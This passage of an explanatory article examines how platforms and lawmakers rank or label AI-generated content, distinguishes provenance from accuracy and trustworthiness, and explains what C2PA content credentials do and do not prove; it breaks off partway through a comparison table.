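# Provenance and trustworthiness in proposals for ranking AI content

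## What is the difference between where content comes from and whether it can be trusted?

An origin rule is a ranking rule that raises, lowers or excludes content depending on whether a human or an AI made it. Platforms and lawmakers increasingly propose such rules for social-media feeds, search results and recommendations. These proposals come as generative AI lets anyone produce text, images and video "at near-zero cost, and near-infinite scale" (Weedon, François and Ponak, 2026, *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem*). Some proposals treat human origin as a sign that content is accurate or legitimate, while others favour human work for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

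The origin of a piece of content is how it came to exist. Whether people should rely on it depends on more than its origin, especially on whether its claims are true and who takes responsibility for them. A photograph can mislead even when its origin is known and no one has altered it. Machine-drafted text can also be entirely accurate.

### How a feed or search engine ranks

A large platform holds far more material than anyone could look through, so its software narrows it down in steps. The first step collects candidates. At YouTube, according to Google's course on recommendation systems, this cuts billions of videos down to hundreds or thousands. A second model then scores those and picks the ten or so to display. Before Google Search can match pages to a query, its programs have to find and download them, analyse them and store them in an index, according to Google's guide to how Search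 works. Not every page gets through every stage.

The social network X publishes code for its main feed, which makes the scoring step easy to see. In the version that X (2026) released in May, a model predicts how likely a given viewer is to take each of fifteen actions on a post, among them liking, replying, sharing, blocking the author and reporting the post. The score is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

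Likes and shares carry positive weights, while blocks and reports carry negative ones. None of the fifteen predictions estimates whether the post is true, so a false post loses points only to the extent that the model predicts viewers will dislike it. Search engines are designed with a different aim, and Google's guide to its ranking systems lists several meant to promote authoritative pages and demote low-quality ones.

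Ranking systems use two kinds of rule alongside scoring. Eligibility rules decide whether an item can be ranked at all. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, a public description of how Facebook suggests posts from strangers, the system first excludes anything that breaks the company's standards or its guidelines for recommendations. Demotion rules show an item to fewer people without removing it. In *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023), Meta says it removes harmful content and reduces the distribution of "problematic or low-quality content". The boundary between exclusion and demotion is loose in practice. Under Google's spam policies, an offending site may rank lower or not appear at all.

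A platform can apply an origin rule at any of these points. An eligibility rule would keep AI-made posts out of the candidate pool, so the platform would never recommend them to strangers, even if followers could still see them. A scoring rule might multiply the score of every AI-made post by 0.5, so that a post that would have scored 0.8 would score 0.4 and rank below a human-made post at 0.5. The platform could also filter posts by origin after scoring. A label doesn't directly change the order, but it may affect later predictions if it changes what viewers click on. Wherever the rule is applied, the platform needs some way to determine who or what made the post.

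### Four posts about a flood

Suppose a river floods a mid-sized town, and four posts compete for space in local feeds that afternoon.

- **Post A** is an eyewitness photograph of the flooded high street, correctly captioned.
- **Post B** is a real photograph of an older flood, which someone presents as today's.
- **Post C** is a safety guide that an AI model drafted and a local official has checked.
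- **Post D** is an AI-generated video of a dam collapse that never happened.

People made A and B, while a model produced the first draft of C and the video in D. A resident deciding whether to leave the house would want to see A and C, and would be better off without B and D. A rule that favours human-made posts raises both A and B in the ranking, and it lowers C along with D unless someone writes an exception for checked work. These four hand-picked cases don't show how common each kind of post is, and the effect of such a rule depends heavily on that.

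### Five properties

**Provenance** is the record of where a piece of content came from, who or what made it, and how it was changed. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which publishes an open technical standard for such records, defines provenance as the facts about the history of a piece of digital content (C2PA, 2025). *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013), which summarises an older standard for the web, adds that people can use provenance to assess quality, reliability or trustworthiness. Someone still has to make that assessment, with the record as an input. C2PA takes the same view of its Content Credentials (signed provenance information attached to a file), which do not indicate whether the recorded information is true. Post B lacks authenticity, though it could have excellent provenance, with the camera, date and place all on file and no edits since.

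**Authenticity** is whether content is what its poster presents it as being. Duranti (2004), writing on electronic records, gives the archivists' definition, under which a record is authentic if it is what it purports to be and nobody has tampered with it. B fails the first condition because it is presented as a picture of today's flood. Nobody has altered the pixels, and the same file would be an authentic photograph in an archive that filed it under the right year. Authenticity therefore depends on both the item and the claim someone makes about it, so inspecting the file alone may not be enough to establish it.

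**Accuracy** is whether the claims a piece of content makes or implies are true. Suppose the water authority issues a bulletin in the morning forecasting that the river will stay below the flood wall, and by noon the river is over it. The bulletin is authentic, because the authority issued it and nobody altered it, but the forecast was wrong. Gilliland-Swetland (2002) notes that archival records in general can be original and intact even if their creators made mistakes or left things out.

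**Trustworthiness** is whether relying on a source or item is warranted, given its competence, honesty and record. An anonymous account that picks a time for the flood's peak out of the air, and happens to hit it, has posted something accurate. Nobody had good reason to rely on it. Duranti's tests for the reliability of a record come close to what is missing here: how complete the record is, how competent and trustworthy its author is, and how much control there was over the process of making it. Post C can do well on these tests because of the official, who knows the town's evacuation routes and answers for the result. (Archivists also describe authenticity as a kind of trustworthiness, that of a record "as a record", which is one reason the words so easily slide into each other.)

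**Legitimacy** is whether content has a rightful place in a setting. After the flood, the council invites residents to comment on a plan for a higher wall. A hydrologist in another country sends in an entirely reliable analysis. The council would do well to read it, but should not count it among residents' views. A resident's comment should be counted even if the resident misremembers how high the water rose. Who wrote a comment is part of what makes it legitimate in such a consultation, but is at most evidence of whether it is accurate.

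### AI-generated, AI-assisted and slop

AI-generated content is content whose substance a model produced with little human input beyond a prompt, such as post D. AI-assisted content is content a person made or checked while using AI for part of the work, such as post C. The difference depends on what people did, which may not be visible in the finished item. If the official had signed the guide without reading it, the guide would be AI-generated, even though every word could be the same.

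"AI slop" is harder to define. A workable definition is low-effort AI-generated content produced in bulk, usually to win attention or money, but there is no agreed definition. Weedon and colleagues, reporting on a March 2026 workshop at Columbia University, found that participants' most persistent disagreements were about definitions and concepts more than facts. Their report collects several competing definitions. One framework lists seven dimensions, including volume, velocity and virality. Chantal Shaib and colleagues at Northeastern University define slop as generic, low-quality or misleading AI-generated content, and had professional editors judge samples of it. The editors' judgements were subjective but reflected recognisable qualities. Style and relevance mattered most in news, while accuracy and structure mattered most in answers to questions. Existing automated tools did not reliably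 reproduce the editors' judgements.

The workshop's own attempt at a definition, the "Slop Funnel", places slop between benign creative uses of AI and clearly harmful ones such as scams. The choice of definition can change how Post D is classified. It counts as slop under Shaib and colleagues' definition because it is misleading. Under the funnel, if its maker meant to cause panic, it belongs with deliberately harmful material, which Weedon and colleagues call "arguably not slop at all". Under either definition, slop is only part of what AI produces, so a rule against slop has to measure something besides origin.

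### From human origin to a higher rank

Many origin rules are based on the inference that an item made by a human is more likely to be true or legitimate, and so should rank higher.

In its statistical form, the first step says that human work is more often accurate than AI work:

P(accurate | human-made) > P(accurate | AI-made)

This is an empirical claim. It may hold for eyewitness photographs but not for safety guides, and whether it holds may change from year to year as models improve or people put them to worse uses. Posts B and C don't refute it, because it allows for exceptions. Post B alone does refute the categorical form, which is that human work is trustworthy as such. Few people would explicitly defend that form, but a rule that places every human-made item above every AI-made one, whatever else the platform knows about them, is hard to justify on grounds of accuracy without assuming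 something very like it.

Even a true statistical claim doesn't settle the second step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 human-made posts about the flood, 90% of them accurate, and 100 AI-made posts, 60% of them accurate. The statistical claim holds by a wide margin. Demoting all the AI-made posts pushes down 40 false ones and 60 accurate ones, and leaves 100 false human-made posts where they were. If there were instead 1,000 AI-made posts and 100 human-made ones, with the same accuracy rates, the rule would push down 400 of the 410 false posts, along with 600 accurate ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much accurate material people can do without, and on what else the platform could have used to sort the posts.

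Usually the platform has other evidence too. It may know how often an account has posted false reports, or that an identical image was online three years ago. Let E stand for all such evidence. Whether a person or an AI made the content then matters for ranking only if P(accurate | human-made, E) still differs from P(accurate | AI-made, E). For post B, the older copy of the image already settles whether the post is accurate, so learning that a person took the photograph adds nothing.

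### The genetic fallacy

A critic might object that judging a claim by where it came from is an error in reasoning. Logic textbooks call this the genetic fallacy, which is judging a belief or practice merely by how it originated. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) gives an example. Researchers in Nazi Germany discovered that smoking harms bystanders, and when Western countries later considered smoking bans, the tobacco industry pointed to where the idea came from. That history has no bearing on whether secondhand smoke is harmful.

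The philosopher Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, explains why such arguments fail and also why some arguments from origin do not. If the cat is on the mat, the belief that it is there is true whether a priest or a convict holds it. But suppose someone with good eyesight formed the belief by looking at the mat from a few feet away in daylight. Beliefs formed in that way are almost always true, so the history of this one is a good reason to accept it. Klement sets out the pattern:

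1. Someone believes a claim.
2. The belief results from a certain process.
3. That process produces true beliefs much more often than false ones.
4. Therefore the claim is true.

The argument is inductively strong but not deductively valid, since a reliable process sometimes errs. The process need not be human. Yudkowsky's *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008) gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. People who cannot work through the possible lines of play themselves can still trust its move because they understand how the program searches those lines.

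It is much harder to argue in reverse, from an unreliable origin to falsehood. As Klement points out, a belief that came from an unreliable process is not therefore likely to be false, since even a magic eight-ball gets half its yes-or-no questions right. Inferring falsehood requires a process that is wrong more often than it is right, so "an AI made it, therefore it is false" would require AI-made posts to be mostly false. Because ranking is comparative, a demotion rule only needs AI-made posts to be accurate less often than the posts they compete with. If someone has shown this, the rule commits no fallacy by using origin. It does go wrong if it keeps counting origin against an item after better evidence has come in. The chemist Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but Yudkowsky argues that experiments have since made the dream irrelevant.

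How much provenance matters also depends on the kind of content. The Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* distinguishes testimony, where facts about the speaker are relevant, from argument, which should be judged on its own merits. Post A is testimony, so its value depends on someone having stood in that street today, which no model could have done. Readers can check much of post C without knowing who wrote it, by comparing its advice with the emergency services' instructions.

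We still have to decide how to describe the process, which Klement notes is a known difficulty for theories of this kind. "A human made it" covers both the witness who took photograph A and the person who recycled photograph B, and "an AI made it" covers both a checked guide and a fabricated disaster. A narrower description, such as "a person at the scene took this today, and their earlier captions have proved accurate", identifies a process that could well be reliable, mostly because of the details after "a person".

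## Which platforms and lawmakers favour human-made content, and what reasons do they give?

Few large platforms rank content by whether a person made it. Far more label AI-generated content, refuse to pay for it, or apply their ordinary rules on spam and deception to it. Lawmakers have concentrated on labels. These measures are easy to confuse, partly because companies say so many of them protect "authenticity". They differ in what they do to content (exclude it from recommendations, demote it, label it, let users filter it or stop paying for it), in what they target (AI origin, low quality or deception) and in the stated reason.

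### Snapchat's rule for Spotlight

Spotlight, Snapchat's public feed of short videos, can show a clip to people who have never heard of its maker. Snap's *Rewarding Authentic Creativity on Spotlight*, an announcement of 31 July 2026, contains the plainest origin rule on a large platform: "wholly AI-generated videos will no longer be eligible for recommendation on Spotlight". People can still upload such videos, and PPC Land, a trade news site for digital advertising, points out that Snap's post mentions no removals, upload blocks or account penalties.

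The rule is in the quality section of Snap's *Content Guidelines for Recommendation Eligibility* (2024), where Snap writes that its ranking "rewards authentic, human-made content" and favours it over videos made entirely with AI tools other than Snapchat's own. Labelling such a video as AI-generated does not change how it is treated. The wording describes a preference in scoring, but it appears in a list of content that is not eligible for recommendation, and the July announcement makes clear that these videos are excluded. The list also includes blurry footage, videos with missing audio, and clips that the poster neither made nor transformed.

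Snap says it favours human-made content because it wants people to find "authentic creativity from real people" on Spotlight. It says that it values original perspectives and personal storytelling, and that the spread of low-quality, repetitive AI content threatens them. It does not claim that human-made videos are more accurate. Snap uses "authentic" to mean roughly "made by a person", whereas in the archivists' sense an AI video is authentic if its maker labels it as AI.

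Snap's guidelines have a separate section on falsehood. Snap bars misleading pictures from recommendation even when they threaten nobody, such as a preview image that shows a snake the size of a bus. This rule applies whether the poster used AI or photo-editing software. Snap restricts political content by source, recommending only partners and creators it has approved in advance.

The two sets of rules give different results for some of the flood posts from the previous section. The invented dam collapse (post D) breaks both the AI rule and the falsehood rule. A clip made from the old flood photograph (post B) would pass the AI rule. It would break only the falsehood rule, or also the rule on unoriginal content if the poster had taken the picture from somebody else. A video version of the official's checked safety guide (post C), with generated pictures and a generated voice, might lose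 its place under the AI rule even if it contained no errors.

The exemption for Snap's own software is harder to reconcile with the stated reason. According to the July announcement, videos that people have edited or enhanced with Snapchat's AI tools stay eligible and carry a "transparency indicator". The guidelines also make AI-generated content eligible if someone created it within Snapchat, without requiring that a person filmed any part of it. Two videos generated entirely from prompts could therefore differ in eligibility because their makers used different companies' tools. Human creativity can't explain that difference, and neither can labelling, since videos made with outside tools lose eligibility even with a label. Two other explanations are possible, though Snap gives neither. It may find it easier to recognise the output of its own tools, and it has a commercial interest in their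 use, having spent two years building generative tools for users and advertisers, as PPC Land notes.

Snap has not said how much editing turns an enhanced video into a generated one, or how the rule treats footage that a person shot and then edited with another company's AI. It concedes that "no detection system is perfect" but doesn't name its method, and it has not published the share of videos affected. Viewers who enjoy AI videos have no setting to bring them back. PPC Land suggests that Snap can exclude these videos more easily than it once could, because the number of people posting to Spotlight has risen by more than 120% in a year, which leaves plenty of other videos to recommend.

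Snap was already emphasising originality in April, when *Still Spotlight…* (2026) promised viewers "fewer synthetic AI videos or widely syndicated posts" and more content from the Snapchat camera, though a syndicated post may be entirely human work. Snap also loosened its payment rules that month. In *Snapchat lowers its standards for monetising content*, a note for a project that tracks changes to platforms' terms, Duong (2026) found that Snap had dropped "formulaic or unoriginal template-based content" from its list of content it would not pay for, along with the list's only mention of AI tools. On paper, Snap therefore became more willing to pay for AI videos a few months before it stopped recommending most of them. The later change limits the effect of the earlier one, because payouts depend on views and videos that Snap doesn't recommend gather views slowly.

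### LinkedIn and the empty post

LinkedIn's May 2026 measures reduce the reach of engagement bait, recycled "thought leadership" and other generic posts, according to Engadget's *LinkedIn doesn't want your AI slop anymore*. LinkedIn's engineers worked with its in-house editors to distinguish posts that add perspective, context or expertise from posts that repeat existing ideas. They also look for signs of machine writing, such as the pattern "it's not X, it's Y". Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop* describes the aim as suppressing AI-generated content without original thought while letting a more valuable post do well "even if its creator used AI".

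On 30 July, the day before Snap's announcement, LinkedIn added a "Seems like AI slop" option to the menu on every post. Its chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, wrote that "slop is hard to define and the definition changes" and that the reports would help the company tune its models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*, also reports that LinkedIn replaced its own "enhance your post" writing tool with a proofreader. Srinivasan said that using AI isn't always bad and that many people refine their thoughts with it.

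LinkedIn's Sam Corrao Clannon told Social Media Today, a trade news site, that reporting a post with the button mainly changes the user's own feed, which will probably show less from that author. LinkedIn reduces the post's wider reach only if many members report it, and then notifies the author about how readers are receiving it. Corrao Clannon said the company internally defines AI slop as content that is "potentially sophisticated or polished in its presentation ...", with no particular experience, perspective or insight behind it.

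That definition would fit a good deal of human writing, including much of what people posted on LinkedIn before chatbots existed. LinkedIn treats AI origin as a sign of empty content, using members' reports of posts that sound machine-made to learn what they find empty. The definition doesn't depend on accuracy either. The flood safety guide is correct and useful, but its advice to move valuables upstairs and keep out of moving water is generic, and adding a personal perspective would make it worse.

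LinkedIn says that more than a million people used the button in its first two weeks, and that content it classifies as AI slop was getting 40% fewer views than a few weeks earlier. Rogelberg (2026), in *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button*, and several other reporters repeated the 40% figure. It is hard to interpret because LinkedIn both classifies the posts and counts the views. TechSpot reports that the company credits the fall to members' reports and changes in its detection systems, so nobody outside can tell how much the button contributed. Changes in detection may also alter which posts are classified as slop, so the two counts may cover different sets of posts. LinkedIn has not said whether the amount of AI-generated content on the site is falling. The 40% figure is reasonable evidence that LinkedIn now shows people less of what it considers slop,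 as it intended, but it doesn't show whether feeds have become more accurate.

### Forty platforms in spring 2025

Snapchat and LinkedIn are two recent cases. In a wider study, *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) gathered the published rules of 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025. They took twenty platforms from an earlier study of content moderation and twenty from a list of the thousand most popular websites. A program searched each platform's terms of service, guidelines, help pages and blogs for AI-related words and collected 2,518 pages. From these, two researchers picked out 431 relevant passages from 29 platforms, which the team sorted by theme.

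Of the 40 platforms, 27 had explicit rules for AI-generated content posted by users. Twenty-five applied their existing bans on things like impersonation, scams and hate speech to AI content. Eighteen had rules on disclosure or labelling, 17 gave users guidance or controls, and 14 governed the output of their own AI tools. Only six limited payment for AI content, and only five (Medium, Pixabay, SoundCloud, Stack Overflow and Yelp) restricted posting or sharing it when it broke no other rule.

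TikTok is typical of most platforms. It asked users to disclose realistic AI content and added its own labels, which users could not remove. It enforced its other guidelines on content "regardless of whether it was altered with AI", so a false video got the same treatment whether a person or AI made it.

The five restrictive platforms show more clearly why someone might want an origin rule. Medium, a site for essays and articles, left fully AI-generated pieces out of its recommendations and barred them from its payment programme, whether or not the writer disclosed the AI. Its policy reads, "Medium is for human storytelling, not AI-generated writing". The rule is similar to Snap's but older. Yelp banned the use of "chatbots or other AI tools to create reviews", including drafts and revisions. Gao and colleagues observed that both sites relied more on demoting AI content in recommendations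 than on finding and removing all of it, which they read as a practical response to unreliable detection.

Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, banned all AI-generated and AI-assisted answers. It argued mainly that there was no point in supplying them, because anyone who wanted a chatbot's answer could already ask a chatbot. It also worried about hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce confident falsehoods. Of all the reasons in the study, this comes closest to a claim about accuracy, but it concerns only the weakness of language models as a source, and Stack Overflow did not say that answers from people are correct.

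Platforms with similar rules may apply them to different content. Only nine of the platforms defined AI-generated content or related terms. TikTok's definition covered any image, video or audio that machine learning had "generated or modified", while Pixiv, a Japanese site for illustrators, counted only work in which AI did all or most of the production. If the witness who took the flood photograph (post A) sharpened it with an AI tool, the picture would be AI-generated under a literal reading of TikTok's definition but human-made under Pixiv's. However, TikTok asked for disclosure only in a narrower class of realistic cases.

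Gao and colleagues recorded platforms' written policies, which may differ from what the platforms enforce. Their sample did not include Snapchat, and they finished collecting data before LinkedIn, YouTube and Pinterest made changes the following year. Their study is best read as a baseline for spring 2025, when a minority of platforms demoted content solely because it was AI-generated, and those that did mostly specialised in writing, art or shared knowledge. Snap has since applied the same practice to a mass-market video feed.

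### Payment, filters and the opposite course

YouTube discourages mass-produced videos by denying them payment. In July 2025 it renamed its rule against "repetitious content" as one against "inauthentic content" and specified that this included mass-produced videos, which it said had never qualified for payment. A year later it renamed the rule again, to "Generic or Repetitive Content", and a spokesperson told Tubefilter, a news site about online video, that this was not a new policy either. Matt Halprin, YouTube's head of trust and safety, said that creators had not found the word "inauthentic" very useful. He distinguished people who use AI to improve original work from operators who turn out large volumes of similar videos for advertising money (The Desk, 2026).

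According to Net Influencer, Halprin divided the barred content into three kinds: generic, repetitive or template-based videos; off-putting or distressing videos; and AI personas that discuss sensitive topics such as finance, law or health care. A person could make either of the first two without AI. The third depends on origin, since a human presenter giving the same advice would not fall into it. Poor advice on these topics can harm viewers' finances or health, so the rule suggests a concern with reliability.

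YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic AI-generated or altered content, and since May 2026 it has shown the label directly below the player, or over the picture in its short videos. It has also begun to add labels itself when its systems detect AI that a creator has not disclosed. The company says none of this affects recommendations or payment, according to The Decoder's *YouTube will try to automatically flag AI videos starting this month* (2026). So a fully synthetic video that is accurately labelled can rank as high on YouTube as any other video, while it loses its place on Spotlight.

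In October 2025 Pinterest introduced controls that let users reduce the amount of AI-generated content in their feeds in beauty, art, fashion and home decor, PPC Land reports. Pixiv offers a simpler switch that hides AI-generated work from search results. Filters like these let a platform accommodate different tastes without having to argue that human work is better. Someone looking for a haircut to show a hairdresser may want pictures of real hair, while someone else may not mind. The platform still has to identify AI content before it can filter it.

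Music services often cite rights and volume. Gao and colleagues found that SoundCloud would pay for AI-made music only if it came from the company's partner tools. This resembles Snap's exemption for its own software, but SoundCloud explained that creators may earn money only from work they own or have licensed. According to Rogelberg, Spotify said in July 2026 that it had removed 75 million bulk uploads and duplicate songs in twelve months. People can upload duplicates too, so these removals target mass production. Spotify's disclosure scheme is also more detailed than most. It has separate entries for vocals, instruments and post-production, so it can describe a song with a human singer and AI-generated drums.

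Meta has taken a different course. In July 2026 it launched Muse Image, an image generator for its users, and previewed a version for video. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, telling investors that the two would "dramatically expand the universe of content" on Meta's platforms and make those platforms more useful and engaging. Meta puts an invisible watermark in the images. In spring 2025 its policy was to label images when its systems detected AI, and to apply the same community standards to all content, AI-generated or not. Instagram gave "transparency and trust" as the reason for labels on its help pages. Zuckerberg's argument concerns supply and engagement and, like Snap's, is not about accuracy.

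### Laws and bills

In the European Union, the main labelling duties come from Article 50 of the AI Act. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, explains that the article divides them between providers, the companies that supply AI systems, and deployers, the organisations and professionals that use them. Providers must support machine-readable marking of their systems' output. Deployers must tell people when content is a deepfake, which the Act defines as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Deployers must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. According to PPC Land, the disclosure duties have applied since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

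The law therefore requires labels on pictures and sound that could deceive people. It exempts text that a human has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. The town's flood guide would probably need no label, because the official checked it and is responsible for it. The dam-collapse video would need one if a media company made it, but might not if a resident made it for fun, since the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

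A draft code of practice from March 2026 proposes one icon for content that AI generated entirely, with no human editorial control beyond the prompt, and another for existing human content that AI has partly changed. The guide fits neither description because a model wrote the first version and a person then took charge of it. Sekwenz argues that setting such thresholds is the main difficulty in labelling.

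The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms and search engines to reduce certain risks to society, and it lists prominent marking of deceptive synthetic media as one measure they can use. The European Commission's 2024 election guidelines under that law recommend clear labels on synthetic or manipulated images, audio and video that "falsely appear authentic or truthful", and recommend that the labels remain when other users share the content. Sekwenz notes that labelling is one of a wider set of measures that includes demotion and removal. These provisions come closer to addressing ranking than anything in Article 50, and they target deceptive election content, whether edited or fully generated.

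Platforms already restrict a great deal of synthetic media in Europe. They must file a statement of reasons when they restrict content, and Sekwenz counted about 153 million statements under the heading "Synthetic Media" between September 2023 and April 2026. About 130 million were for removals, 19 million for demotions and 1.4 million for labels. The heading describes the content, which may have been restricted for another reason, so the 19 million demotions weren't necessarily for being AI-made. An AI-generated advertisement that Facebook removed as a scam, for example, would count under this heading. The number of statements also differs from the number of items, and the count excludes labels that platforms apply outside this reporting system.

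According to Gao and colleagues, China was the only country with nationwide rules requiring labels on every kind of AI-generated content, wherever people publish it online. The rules apply whether or not the content could deceive anyone, so even an obviously fantastical AI-generated cartoon needs a label. YouTube, by contrast, exempts clearly unrealistic and animated content from its disclosure requirement.

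A New York State Assembly bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), introduced in September, would require a search engine that displays AI-generated information to inform the user "in clear, plain language". The notice would appear directly above the information, in the same font size, and again as a watermark across it. Each violation could cost up to $5,000. The bill's text contains no finding that AI-generated information is less accurate. It is also unclear whether the duty covers only summaries that the search engine writes itself or also AI-written pages by others in its results. If it covers both, the search engine would have to determine the origin of everything it lists.

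A requirement to label AI content does not oblige platforms to rank it lower. A search engine could comply with the New York bill and keep its AI summary at the top of the page. A platform could put a prominent label on a deepfake, as Article 50 and the election guidelines envisage, and still recommend it to millions. Labels may make it easier to rank content by origin, because they provide a ready-made signal, but the platform still decides whether to demote labelled content.

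### The reasons compared

"Authentic" has had at least three meanings in these policies: made by a person (Snap), not mass-produced (YouTube until July 2026) and not generic (LinkedIn). European law uses the word in a fourth sense, close to the one archivists use, to mean that content is what it appears to be. The policies don't support the conclusion that platforms regard human work as more truthful, though a reader who confuses these meanings could easily draw it.

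None of them treats human origin as sufficient for legitimacy either. Snap and Medium come closest, since both describe their recommendations as a place for human work. This makes human origin a condition of entry, which a site may reasonably set for itself, though Snap waives it for its own tools. Human-made clips and articles must still satisfy every other rule. Three other policies suggest a connection between human origin and accuracy or trust without stating it. The table sorts the main rules by the reason behind them. Its entries for Medium, Stack Overflow, SoundCloud and Instagram are as of spring 2025.

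| Human origin and accuracy or legitimacy | Rule | Lever | Target | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equates them | None of these rules | – | – | – |
| Suggests a link with legitimacy | Snap, Spotlight | Exclusion from recommendation | AI origin, except Snapchat's own tools | Authentic creativity from real people |
| | Medium | Exclusion from recommendation and payment | AI origin | A site for human storytelling |
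| Suggests a link with accuracy or trust | Stack Overflow | Ban | AI origin | Little demand; risk of hallucination |
| | YouTube, AI personas | Loss of payment | AI personas on sensitive topics | Clearer guidance for creators; the topics suggest a concern with reliability |
| | Instagram | Label | AI-generated or altered media | Transparency and trust |
| Rests on other aims | LinkedIn | Demotion and user reports | Posts without substance | Real people and real perspectives |
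| | YouTube, generic or repetitive content | Loss of payment | Mass production | Rewarding original work |
| | Pinterest | User filter | AI origin | Users' control over their feeds |
| | SoundCloud | Loss of payment | AI music from outside its partner tools | Ownership and licensing |
| | EU AI Act, Article 50 | Label | Deepfakes and unreviewed public-interest text | Protection against deception |
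| | EU election guidelines | Label, alongside demotion and removal | Deceptive synthetic media | Reducing risks to elections |
| | New York search bill | Label | AI-generated information in search | Informing users |

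## What does a C2PA credential prove?

To apply an origin rule, a platform needs to find out how a file came to exist. It can ask the person who posts the file, use a classifier to guess from the content, or read a record attached to the file. The most developed such record is the Content Credential, which C2PA's standard defines. A valid credential proves that a signer made certain statements about a file and that the file has not changed since. It does not prove that those statements are true or that the file shows what its caption claims.

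Version 2.4 of the standard was current in July 2026, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026). Version 2.3, which C2PA (2026) published in January, describes the mechanism in detail. Little of the underlying technology is new, because C2PA chose established components where it could, including the type of certificate that secures websites.

### From the shutter to the signature

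Suppose the resident who took the flood photograph in post A used a camera that supports the standard. After the shutter closes, the camera's software carries out five steps:

1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the file. They can cover the camera model, the settings, the time and the place.
2. It computes a hash of the picture, a short string derived from the file's bytes, and stores it in a further assertion. Changing a single pixel would produce a different hash.
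3. It lists all the assertions, with a hash of each, in a document called the claim.
4. It signs the claim with a private key, a secret number stored in the camera.
5. It packs the assertions, the claim and the signature into a manifest and embeds the manifest in the file.

"Content Credential" is the everyday name for a manifest. In symbols, the steps amount to:

h = H(picture)

claim = list of assertion hashes, including the hash of the assertion that holds h

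s = Sign(private key, claim)

Anyone can check the signature s with the matching public key, which can verify signatures but cannot make them. Someone who altered the picture would have to replace h to match. That would change the hash of the assertion holding h, and therefore the claim, so the old signature would no longer be valid.

The manifest is stored inside the file and can't contain a hash of itself, so the hash calculation leaves it out. The standard also lets the software leave out ordinary metadata, such as an unverified user name. "The file has not changed" therefore means only that the hashed parts have not changed. These include the picture itself but may not include text stored with it.

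According to C2PA's developer guidance, every standard manifest must state whether the file is new or an existing file opened for editing. New content also needs a source type, which an AI image generator uses to record that a model made the picture. *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) introduces C2PA's July 2026 white paper on using these records for synthetic and non-synthetic content.

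A signature is only useful if people know whose key made it. A certificate links the key to a signer, and a certificate authority vouches for the link. C2PA maintains a trust list of the authorities it recognises. These authorities issue certificates to hardware and software, so the signer of photograph A would be the camera, and the resident's name need not appear anywhere. The camera can also obtain a time-stamp from an independent service, which proves that the signature existed by a certain moment, but not when the resident took the picture.

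Later edits add further manifests. If a local newspaper crops and brightens photograph A in a program that supports the standard, the program writes a second manifest that describes the edits, refers to the original, contains a hash of the new version and has its own signature. An editor may remove an earlier assertion, such as the location of the resident's house, but the new manifest must declare the removal. A program that doesn't support the standard will either discard the manifests or leave a hash that no longer matches the photograph.

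### How a viewer's software checks the record

A validator is a program that reads credentials. It finds the newest manifest, checks the signature, and traces the certificate to an authority it recognises. It also checks whether the certificate had expired or been revoked, compares the assertions with their hashes, and recomputes the hash of the picture.

C2PA defines three grades of manifest. A "well-formed" manifest follows the format. A "valid" manifest also has a sound signature and has not changed since signing. A "trusted" manifest is a valid one from a signer whose certificate the validator accepts, normally through the trust list. Someone with a certificate from an unknown issuer can therefore produce a manifest that is valid but not trusted.

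C2PA also runs a conformance programme, which tests whether products implement the standard correctly and securely. The programme can expose badly made software, but it does not check whether what people later sign with that software is true.

### What the check leaves open

One of C2PA's guiding principles, reproduced in its specification, is that the standard should not make "value judgments" about whether provenance data is good or bad. A validator should establish only that the assertions belong to the file, are correctly formed and have not been tampered with. The specification's trust model covers the signer's identity. Viewers decide whether the assertions are true, using that identity and any other available evidence.

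*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), also concludes that "validated provenance data is not proof that the content is true". According to the report, whether to believe a signed file depends on how much the viewer trusts the signer. Microsoft co-founded C2PA and has good reason to promote it, so the long list of weaknesses in its report is more persuasive.

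The word "authenticity" in C2PA's name can make this limit easy to miss. The specification defines it as a set of facts about content that anyone can verify cryptographically as free from tampering, which covers only half of the archivists' test. Young and colleagues use "authentic media" to mean anything a camera or microphone captured. Post B is authentic in both senses but fails the other half of the archivists' test, because someone presents it as a picture of today's flood.

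### A wrong date, a photographed screen and a revoked certificate

In 2025 a photographer took a picture with a borrowed Leica M11-P, a camera that signs its photographs, without first setting its clock. The signed record listed the wrong date, a focal length of zero, and a lens adapter that the photographer was fairly sure he had not attached. Nobody was trying to deceive anyone, and the signature worked as designed. It protects the recorded date from tampering whether or not that date is correct.

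A credential can also mislead when every assertion in it is true. If someone points a C2PA camera at an AI-generated picture on a screen, the camera signs the result as an ordinary capture. This is accurate, because light from the screen did reach the sensor at that time, but a viewer would be wrong to infer that the scene existed. The standard allows cameras to include a depth map assertion, which might reveal that the camera faced a flat surface, but doesn't require it.

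Nikon's case was more serious because the signing process itself failed. The company revoked its certificates in 2025 after one of its cameras signed images that the camera had not taken. A validator without information about the flaw would have had no basis for rejecting those images. Revocation fixes this only for validators with up-to-date information. It can also invalidate honest photographers' pictures, because under the standard a manifest without an independent time-stamp stops being valid once the issuer revokes the signer's certificate.

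### Posts A and B

Photographs A and B could carry equally good credentials if both came from cameras that worked properly, even if B's camera signed its photograph three years ago.

| Question | Post A | Post B | Does a trusted credential settle it? |
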